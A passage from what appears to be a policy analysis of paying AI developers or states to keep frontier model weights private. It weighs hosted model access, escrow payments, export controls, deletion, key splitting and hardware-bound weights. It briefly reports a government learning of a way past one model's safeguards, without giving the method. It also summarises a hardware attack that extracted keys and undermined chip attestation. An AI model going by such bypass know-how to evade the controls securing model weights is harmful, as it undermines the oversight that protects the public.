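A clawback can fail because the holdout has spent the money, moved it abroad or gone bankrupt. A payer can avoid this problem by offering a benefit that the holdout uses up as it arrives, such as hosted access to the best closed models. The payer gives the holdout access to each new model at launch, as long as the holdout has kept its own weights private. If the holdout releases them, the payer can close the account and refuse access to the next model without having to recover money or go to court.

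Access to new models is a suitable reward for withholding weights because the option to release them never expires, and access renews with each generation. Under a schedule of instalments, the recipient has least to lose just after each payment. With hosted access, the provider can cut off the current model on any day, and another model is usually on the way. Nobody knows which generation will be the last, so there is also no known final period, which is what makes the bargain fail in Shavell and Spier's game.

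Access may also cost the payer less than it is worth to the holdout. If the holdout values access to one model generation at $150 million and providing it costs the payer $40 million in computing, the payer saves only $40 million by defaulting. It therefore has less reason to default than if it owed $150 million in cash.

### One release against a stream of access

Suppose that access to each new model is worth $150 million to the holdout, that a new model arrives every six months, and that the holdout discounts at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year. The discount factor for one generation, d, is then e^(−0.05), or about 0.951. If access is certain to continue, all future generations together are worth

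150 × d ÷ (1 − d) ≈ $2,926 million.

This is about $2.9 billion, nearly three times the gain from a single $1 billion release. This total excludes the unused part of the current generation, which would add at most $150 million.

Now suppose that each renewal has only a 50 per cent chance and that a refusal is final. The holdout has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the next generation, 25 per cent of reaching the one after, and so on. Future access is then worth

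150 × 0.5d ÷ (1 − 0.5d) ≈ $136 million.

For access alone to outweigh the $1 billion release, each renewal would need a chance of about 91 per cent.

Whether the holdout should wait depends heavily on whether a refusal is final. If each generation had a separate 50 per cent chance of being delivered, regardless of what happened before, the holdout could expect half of the assured stream, or about $1.46 billion, and would still do better to wait. A payer that sometimes cannot deliver is therefore much less of a problem than one that may stop delivering permanently.

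A holdout can also wait to see whether it gets the next model, and release its weights if it doesn't. If the gain from release stays constant at $1 billion, waiting six months costs about $49 million in present value. A 50 per cent chance of access is worth about $71 million, so the holdout waits. If the gain halves every six months, however, waiting is worth at most about $547 million, so the holdout releases at once. An unreliable promise of access is therefore most damaging for a new model whose release gain is falling fast.

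The exclusion also has to last, because missing two generations would cost the holdout about $278 million, far less than it gained from the release. The payer would have to refuse access for nine generations, or four and a half years, before the loss exceeded $1 billion. The payer can probably keep refusing a holdout that had only one model worth releasing, because it wants nothing more from that holdout after the release.

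### A new model every generation

Most developers have another model on the way. A developer that leaves the agreement loses all future access, but it can release every later model. If each one brings in $1 billion when it is ready, the whole series is worth $1,000 million ÷ (1 − d), or about $20.5 billion. Access is worth far less, at $2.9 billion even if it is certain.

In general, a holdout keeps its weights private if staying in the agreement is worth at least as much as releasing its present model and every later one. When access and the release gain are the same in every generation, this condition becomes simple. Let a be the value of one generation of access, G the gain from releasing one model, and q the chance that the payer renews access. By waiting one generation before it starts to release, the holdout gives up G and gets one more chance of access. After that, it releases every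 model either way. Waiting pays when

q × d × a ≥ G.

Access to the next model generation must by itself be worth enough to make up for the gain forgone by not releasing the current weights. If that gain is $1 billion, access must be worth about $1.051 billion if renewal is certain and about $2.1 billion if the chance of renewal is 50 per cent.

| Holdout's position | Future access | Gain from releasing |
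|---|---|---|
| One model, renewal certain | $2,926 million | $1,000 million |
| One model, 50% chance of each renewal, refusal final | $136 million | $1,000 million |
| One model, 50% chance of each renewal, refusal temporary | $1,463 million | $1,000 million |
| New model every generation, renewal certain | $2,926 million | $20,504 million |

A payer could make up the shortfall in cash. If access is worth $150 million, the payer would have to add about $901 million in cash per generation, so access would cover about a seventh of the total.

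Less valuable access is enough to persuade a holdout that is slowing down or falling behind. If the holdout finishes one model a year while the payer launches one every six months, the holdout receives two generations of access for each release it gives up. Each generation of access then has to be worth only about $539 million. And if the holdout would gain at most about 69 per cent as much from releasing each new model as from releasing the previous one, assured access worth $150 million is enough without any cash.

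A series of models also weakens the payer's threat to withhold access. After the holdout releases one model, the payer still wants its next one kept private and may offer access again in return. A holdout that expects this will treat the loss of access as temporary.

### What access is worth

Access is worth only what it adds beyond the models the holdout could use anyway. Suppose the holdout gains $25 million a month from having a better model than the best open one. If open models need six months to catch up with each generation, access is worth $150 million. If they need four months, roughly the average lag for general capability, access is worth $100 million and the assured stream falls to about $1.95 billion. If they need two months, the stream is worth about $975 million, slightly less than a single release.

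When the payer refuses access to a holdout that would have had to pay for it, the holdout loses only the difference between what the access is worth to it and the price. The payer therefore has to offer something more than an ordinary subscription, such as free use, earlier use or a model that it doesn't sell to the public.

Safeguards can make access less useful. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026 with stricter filters against cyberattacks, it warned that an older model would temporarily handle some routine coding and debugging, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. An agreement that promised only "access" would not protect the holdout against this kind of change.

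A refusal also has little effect if another supplier offers something similar. If Anthropic turned a developer away and OpenAI or Google accepted it, the developer would only have to switch suppliers. The leading laboratories would have to refuse together, and in the United States they might need the kind of antitrust protection that Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose for other purposes.

States value access for reasons that have little to do with selling AI. In HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, David Wroe of the organisation Good Ancestors says Australia obviously wants to be first in line for the most advanced American technology. A government could use a strong model to find flaws in its hospitals' software or its power grid. But the government that benefits may not control the weights. If France received access in return for Mistral not releasing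 its weights, the benefit would go to French ministries, so France would have to compensate Mistral or compel it to comply.

### When access trains the next model

If a rival developer uses its access for distillation, the payer may be helping to improve the next weights it wants that developer to withhold.

Anthropic attributes the suspected distillation of its Claude models to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times. Moonshot says Kimi K3 owes its performance to changes in the model's architecture. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. This is a single anonymous account, and a shortage of computing power is another likely cause of the delay. If the account is correct, access to American models is valuable to a rival mainly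 for distillation, the use the payer would most like to prevent.

Distillation probably helps with some stages of training more than others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects that efforts to block it will affect post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines what a model can do. This would slow intermediate releases first. Flagship models depend more on large pre-training runs, which need computing power that access to another model doesn't provide.

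Post-training is becoming a larger part of model development, though. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would use 55 per cent by late 2026. If other developers make the same shift, a hosted model's answers will be useful for more of their work.

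Distillation could undo an agreement. Suppose a holdout has a new $1 billion model each generation and access is worth $1.1 billion per generation to it, just above the $1,051 million required to keep it from releasing. If distillation permanently raises the gain from releasing each new model by 20 per cent, the requirement rises to about $1,262 million and the holdout releases. Distillation also makes access more valuable, but only to the extent that the holdout can profit from a better model without publishing it, for example by selling hosted access.

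The payer can limit the damage by restricting what it offers. It could provide a model one generation behind its best, or one specialised for medicine or software repair. It could also limit the number of requests, hide the model's reasoning and monitor how the holdout uses it. If the holdout is a state, the payer could give accounts to hospitals and security agencies but not to the state's AI laboratories. These restrictions reduce the value of access more for a rival developer than for an ordinary user. Access is therefore a better inducement for a state that mainly wants to use AI than for a laboratory that wants to overtake the payer.

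The suspected campaigns also show how hard it is to exclude anyone from a model that millions of people can use. A developer the payer has refused can try to open accounts under other names or buy access through a reseller. The payer can enforce a refusal much better when it has vetted every user. But it usually restricts a model this way because the model is dangerous, so it will hesitate to give a holdout access at all.

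### Sharing technology to prevent a race

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from GovAI, Stafford and Trager (2022) formally model the idea of rewarding restraint with technology. Two states compete to develop a transformative form of AI. In each period, a state that pays for research may make a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown level of knowledge, a discovery proves transformative, and from then on the state that made it gains and the other loses.

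Under the bargain that Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently. The leader no longer has to fear losing the race, the laggard gains useful knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

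The bargain can depend on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race. At two discoveries, both sides keep the bargain. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard no longer threatens it enough. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can help, because they make a distant rival worth sharing with. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss to a quarter in the same example, the leader wouldn't share at any gap.

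Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries. Eventually it is so far behind that it would not race even without the payments, so the leader stops them. The laggard foresees this and resumes research just before that point. Expecting that, the leader would stop paying earlier, and the laggard would resume research earlier still, so the bargain fails from the start, as in Shavell and Spier's game with a known last period. This happens when discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is probably a long way off. In other cases in the draft, only cash works.

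Stafford and Trager mention hosted access only in a footnote, as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing the knowledge behind the technology. Hosted access seems to have the same weakness as cash, since a laggard that uses the leader's models without learning how to build them still falls behind.

Under an agreement about weights, by contrast, the holdout can continue its own research and need only keep the results private. It can therefore threaten release again with each model it trains, whatever the payer shares. But a developer held back by tighter chip controls may release its weights while it still has something to gain, just as Spaniel's state may build a bomb if it expects to lose the ability to do so. If the payer promises future access while trying to widen its lead, the holdout has reason to doubt the promise.

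The draft's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained a right to take part in exchanges of civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that this offer was essential to getting the treaty accepted. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States meant the offer as a bargain, but agrees that other states demanded something in return for joining.

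Civilian nuclear help created a problem similar to distillation, because much of the knowledge is also useful for building a bomb. Some of the studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that states that received technical help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and one also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require that recipients join non-proliferation agreements. For AI, this suggests making access to new models conditional, from the start, on a commitment not to release weights.

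Exporters could offer or withhold AI chips in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Like models, chips come in generations, so exporters can refuse the next one to a state that breaks its commitments. Unlike the host of a model, they can't switch off what they have already delivered. But they could enforce a refusal more easily than competing AI laboratories could, because only one to three companies control many steps of the chip supply chain.

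The US government may already be able to offer access to computing in exchange for developers withholding their weights. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, some overseas data centres need permission to keep providing large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Lin reports that the Commerce Department will consider requests case by case. In principle, it could grant temporary permission to data centres whose customers withhold their weights. Moonshot relies heavily on overseas computing, so losing access would hurt it considerably. But the computing would also help it train a stronger next model, so the US government would face the same conflict as with distillation.

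### Restricted models in 2026

Developers already decide who may use their most capable models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work under its Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that access to the later Mythos 5.1 remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

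OpenAI restricts particular capabilities as well as whole models. In September 2026 it offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely, but it reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A payer could likewise give a holdout the ordinary model but provide the restricted capabilities only if the holdout does not release its own model weights.

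Anthropic's handling of Mythos closely matches the mechanism, since the company decides with each version who gets it. But Project Glasswing is meant to help defenders, and Anthropic does not appear to have asked its partners to withhold weights in return. Two of the launch partners, Amazon and Nvidia, publish open-weight models. Their participation shows that a laboratory can run a renewable system of vetted access, but not that anyone would give up a release to stay in it.

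### The directive of 12 June 2026

A developer can keep a promise of access only while its government permits it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in response to a Commerce Department letter it received on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models, but did not affect the company's other models.

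The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. This is the company's own account, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

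The government then restored access in stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. HeadTopics reports that Mythos returned more slowly, and that the ban on foreign users was only partly relaxed after a couple of months. The ban had also covered the security agencies of Australia, one of America's closest intelligence partners.

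The episode shows that withholding a model is technically easy. A host can switch it off the same day without the holdout's cooperation. Switching it off for only one group of users is harder, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown showed, so a payer that wants to exclude a single holdout has to know who its users are.

The episode also shows how a holdout could lose access without breaking any promise. If $150 million of access is spread evenly over six months, a 19-day interruption costs the holdout about $16 million. A holdout that expects access to return would have little reason to release the weights over that loss. But on the first day, Anthropic's customers didn't know whether the interruption would last three weeks or be permanent. A holdout that thought it was permanent would no longer expect the $2.9 billion stream and might release the weights before anyone corrected the misunderstanding.

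Future access still depends on the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releasing future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). After talks with the government, OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like the idea of the government picking the customers.

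Anthropic's dispute with the US government makes the company's position harder for a foreign holdout to judge. In February 2026, after Anthropic asked for limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation but an appeals court upheld another. A foreign laboratory could keep its side of an agreement and still lose access because of a dispute between its supplier and the supplier's own government.

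An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the payer to give the holdout cash whenever it loses access through no fault of its own. At $150 million per generation, the payer would owe about $820,000 for each day of interruption. A $150 million escrow deposit would cover six months, which should be long enough to settle most disputes. By paying, the payer would also signal that it regarded the interruption as temporary. The US government could add a licence covering several model generations, although a later administration might revoke it.

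### If frontier releases pause

The mechanism depends on a steady supply of new models. If the payer launches one every year instead of every six months, and each is still worth $150 million, the value of the assured stream falls from $2.9 billion to about $1.4 billion. A two-year halt followed by normal releases would reduce it less, to about $2.4 billion, because the stream would only be delayed. Both calculations assume that the payer keeps its lead.

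If the holdout continues to train during the halt, it may catch up within months. Access to the payer's newest model would then add little to what the holdout already has, while its gain from releasing weights may rise because its own model is now among the best. The payer would lose its main inducement when it most needed one. Dario Amodei has similarly argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. A payer that doesn't know how large a lead it needs will probably be reluctant to give a rival access even when its lead is comfortable.

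A pause is easier to manage if it applies to both sides, because a holdout that also stops training has no new models to release, and the payer need only compensate it for withholding the ones it has. If only public launches stopped, access could become more valuable, because vetted users would keep receiving better models while everyone else waited.

The holdout may not know which kind of pause it faces. Stafford and Trager consider a version of their bargain where the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, and the leader instead shares something on fixed dates. This can still work but may break down by accident, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing to share from one that is cheating. Similarly, a laboratory that says it has stopped for safety reasons might be using a new model internally or offering it to favoured customers.

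The payer could promise the holdout access to any model it offers to an outside customer, and let an inspector check the customer list. For every six months without a new model, the payer could give the holdout $150 million in cash instead. That would protect the holdout against a long pause, but a payer that halted releases for two years would owe $600 million while it had no new models to sell.

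## How long payments must last and how they can end

Paying a developer or state to withhold weights for a fixed term isn't enough, because the recipient could release them the day after the last payment. Payments can safely end once the recipient has nothing to gain from a release or a release would no longer harm the payer.

### When the gain runs out and when the harm runs out

In the example of the $1 billion gain that halves every six months, $62.5 million is left after two years and about $16 million after three. If the payer stops after two years, the holdout can therefore still gain $62.5 million by publishing. Continuing to pay would add little to the total cost, since the payments due after the second year make up only about 5 per cent of the present value of the whole stream, and those due after the third about 1 per cent.

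The gain from publishing keeps halving without reaching zero, but publishing also has costs that don't fade, such as legal risk. If these costs came to $20 million, the holdout would have nothing to gain by publishing after about two years and ten months, and the payer could stop paying. Both sides can work out that date in advance, which is why the bargain collapses in Shavell and Spier's game. But it collapses only if the payer is free to stop early. If an escrow agent pays each instalment at the end of its quarter, the holdout has to wait until then to collect the last one.

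The harm usually lasts longer than the gain. Suppose a release would do $3 billion of harm today, and that the harm falls by a fifth each year as hospitals and companies replace old software. After three years it is still about $1.5 billion, roughly a hundred times the remaining gain. It takes about 21 years to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value. For most of that time the holdout would need no payment for restraint. But it would also have little reason to spend money guarding an old file from thieves, and if it went bankrupt, a liquidator might sell the file. The payer may therefore want to keep paying for secure storage after it stops paying for restraint.

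A release can stop being harmful while the holdout still stands to gain from it. Suppose the payer mainly fears that a model could break into one type of power-grid controller, and the grid operators replace those controllers within six months. The holdout still has $500 million to gain from a release, but the payer no longer minds, so it should stop paying and let the holdout publish. Under the smallest flow, this leaves the holdout no worse off, because the payments it loses are worth exactly what it gains by publishing. The payer can be trusted to judge when to stop if it would bear all the harm. Otherwise it may stop too soon, so other countries at risk should have a say.

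### One agreement for each model

A separate agreement for each model is simplest, because models reach these stopping points at different times. If a developer finishes a model every six months and each agreement lasts three years, six agreements run at once. Ending agreements at three years saves very little. Just after each new model is finished, the payer owes about $244 million a month, compared with $248 million if payments never ended.

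Separate agreements can still support one another. In the vesting schedule described earlier, the holdout has no margin on a new model's first day, but it already has money in escrow for its older models.

| Age of model | Release gain | Left in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| New | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 6 months | $500 million | $1,000 million |
| 1 year | $250 million | $500 million |
| 18 months | $125 million | $250 million |
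| 2 years | $62.5 million | $125 million |
| Total | $1,937.5 million | $2,875 million |

If a deliberate release of any one model forfeited the money held for all of them, a holdout that broke the agreements would do best to release every model at once, and it would still lose $937.5 million on balance. The gain from the newest model would have to nearly double before breaking the agreements became profitable. But a dispute over a two-year-old model could put almost $2.9 billion at risk. The forfeiture should therefore apply only when the independent panel finds that the holdout released a model deliberately. A leak should affect only the account for the leaked model.

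If another developer publishes a model equal to one the holdout is withholding, the agreements for that model and any weaker ones should end, but only once the public can download the rival's weights. The holdout should keep what it has already earned and be free to publish those models. Agreements for stronger models should continue. For example, if the rival's model matched the holdout's one-year-old model, three of the five agreements would end, and the margin protecting the other two would fall from $937.5 million to $500 million.

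The payer also has to offset the holdout's temptation to publish before such a rival does. Let h be the yearly rate at which a rival publishes an equal model, and suppose that this wipes out the holdout's gain. The smallest flow becomes

p(t) = (r + h)G(t) − G′(t).

With h at 0.5, an average wait of two years, the first month's payment in the $1 billion example rises from $124 million to about $166 million. The expected present value of all the payments is still $1 billion, because the higher payments will probably stop sooner. The payer could instead promise compensation when a rival publishes, but a holdout that would collect hundreds of millions of dollars from a rival's success might help the rival.

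### Deleting the weights

All these arrangements secure restraint only while the payer keeps paying. The payer could stop for good if the developer or state could no longer release the weights, and the most direct way to ensure that is to destroy every copy.

Inspectors can check that a particular machine no longer holds a model's weights. In one method, they fill its entire memory with random data and ask for the data back, which the machine can return only if it has overwritten everything else. But they can't show that no copy exists elsewhere. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can use access logs to check that nobody copied the file through the official systems, as long as they trust the people who kept the logs.

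Deletion also leaves the developer with its training data, code and staff, so it can train the model again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the original training run cost $300 million, an equally capable model would cost about $100 million to train a year later, when releasing it would still bring in $250 million. A payer who relied on deletion would therefore have to forbid retraining as well.

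Deletion makes the most sense for old models that the developer no longer sells. Even then, some developers may refuse. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released for public use for at least as long as the company exists.

### Custody, divided keys and locked chips

A third party could instead keep the only copy of the weights and run the model for the developer, which would still earn money from hosted access. States have used custody for nuclear material. In December 2015, for example, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. Unlike uranium, weights can be copied, so custody works only if the developer never has an unprotected copy. The custodian would therefore also have to train the model on its own machines and release only the model's answers. Cloud companies already have most of the equipment for this, though their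 customers can normally download the weights of models they train. Both sides would also have to trust the custodian's staff, security and government.

If the key is divided, nobody has to trust a single party to that extent. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the key into shares for itself, the payer and a neutral organisation, so that any two of them can unlock the file. The mathematics, which dates from 1979, guarantees that one share alone reveals nothing about the key. The method is well tested. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, keeps the system's master key at two sites, and using it at either site requires at least three of seven designated card holders.

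Divided keys protect a model in storage. To run the model, someone has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer it runs on may be able to copy them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are still far too slow for the largest models. Divided keys therefore suit a model that the developer has retired or agreed not to use at all.

Hardware binding is meant to protect a model while it is running. The developer encrypts the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, using keys sealed inside the chips. Before receiving the weights, each chip proves to an outsider that it is genuine and is running approved software, a check called remote attestation. Nvidia has sold AI accelerators with these features since the H100.

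The technology was designed mainly to protect a customer's data from the company that hosts it, and it is much weaker against a hardware owner with tools and time. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and undermined the attestation that Nvidia's system relies on. The attack requires physical access to the inside of a server, which a developer has if it runs its model on its own servers. The MIRI draft describes remote attestation as at an early stage and says inspectors will probably need continuing physical access to the chips at first.

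Hardware binding also requires trust in the chip maker, which may profit when more people can run a model. A foreign state may trust the chip maker even less. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market.

An imperfect lock can still help payments end, because the holdout would have to spend money to break it. If defeating the lock and evading the inspectors would cost $100 million, the net gain in the $1 billion example starts at $900 million and falls to zero after about 20 months. This does little to reduce the early payments, when the gain is ten times the cost of breaking the lock, but it could eliminate the small payments that would otherwise remain later.

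### China's draft export rules

A government can also restrict releases by law. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

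Model weights fall mainly under the licensing rules. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough to bring a model's core technology under control:

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
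- The model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes source code, architecture and weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that giving a foreign customer the weights can count as an export even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property. Hosted access would not need a licence.

The thresholds differ greatly in which models they cover. According to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of it. Four recent models, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. Alibaba announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could also deliberately stay just below the limit. The top-ten test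 is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts and allows measures as different as safety, usage and training efficiency.

The draft treats open releases leniently and exempts technology that is already public. The ministry promises to license restricted models automatically, more or less on filing, when developers want to open them, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear what this would mean in practice, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The promise of automatic licences covers only restricted technologies, not banned ones, and the draft would ban exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code.

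ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, much as the state Spaniel describes may hurry to build a bomb. Proposing a future ban on releases, or future payments for only unreleased models, risks causing the same rush.

The policy's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax said its registration also covered some models it had not yet released, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

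The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published final rules by 4 December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the final scope is still to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the rules a proposal.

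Under the draft, a model that reaches neither the computing nor the parameter threshold would become free to export once it dropped out of the top ten. The ministry has also said it will remove technology from the catalogue once it is no longer advanced. These tests depend on a model's commercial and strategic value, not on the harm its release would do, so a payer might need a separate agreement that lasts longer.

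### When the state holds the option

If a licensing rule requires Moonshot to get a licence before publishing its next model, the government can refuse, so a payer has to deal with Beijing as well as the developer. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting companies release open models for now while making clear that it can stop them.

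Paying the Chinese government instead of individual developers could cost less. If three Chinese developers have equal models and each would gain $1 billion by being the first to publish, a payer who deals with them separately may have to offer $3 billion. The country gains much less from the second and third releases than from the first, so a government that controlled all three developers might accept little more than $1 billion. A single deal would also prevent the last developer from holding out for a higher price. But the government might want payment for benefits that no developer would charge for, such as the influence China gains when other countries build on Chinese models.

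The same government could also approve all three releases in one day. A firm that has lost the option to publish can't sell that option, but the state still has it and can use it whenever its policy changes. The payments would therefore have to continue for as long as a release would do harm.

The US government has already reversed a control on weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Chinese draft. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). China's government has also repeatedly added technologies to its catalogue and removed others since 2001, according to 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*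 (2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua. The article also says that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will get extra help with the exports needed for joint projects, so the state could pass restricted weights to chosen partners without publishing them.

A change in the law tends to give some warning. China, for example, allowed a month for comments on its draft. A developer can upload a file without telling anyone, and an automatic licence would give no warning either, because officials could approve a release on the day the developer applied. A payer could ask the state for 30 days' notice before it licensed any covered model, and for a veto on transfers to other governments.

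### A treaty that stops training

The MIRI draft would instead let existing models stay in use, to keep their benefits while preventing more capable ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above about 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in China's draft, and the largest Chinese models have already used about 20 times the computing that the ban would allow.

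The paper acknowledges that this depends on stopping early enough. If a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. Payment for restraint starts from that situation, since the payer believes a finished model is already too dangerous to publish.

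A halt to training would nevertheless make payments easier to end. In the example of a developer that launches a new $1 billion model every six months, the payments for all present and future models are worth about $21.5 billion just after a launch. If training stopped that day, the payments would only have to cover existing models, and the total would fall to about $2 billion.

A halt to the development of better models might make the payments last longer, because new models would no longer erode the gains from releasing the weights. If those gains stopped falling, the payer would owe about $200 million a year for as long as it wanted the weights withheld. The agreement could then end only when a release had become harmless. A halt would make that more likely by giving defenders more time. MIRI's researchers expect that a halt might have to last for decades.

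The treaty's limits on hardware would also reduce the harm if someone published the weights. It would prohibit clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Moonshot recommends several times as many chips for running Kimi K3, so few people could run a model of that size at full scale without an inspector noticing. Someone with 16 chips could still run a smaller version.
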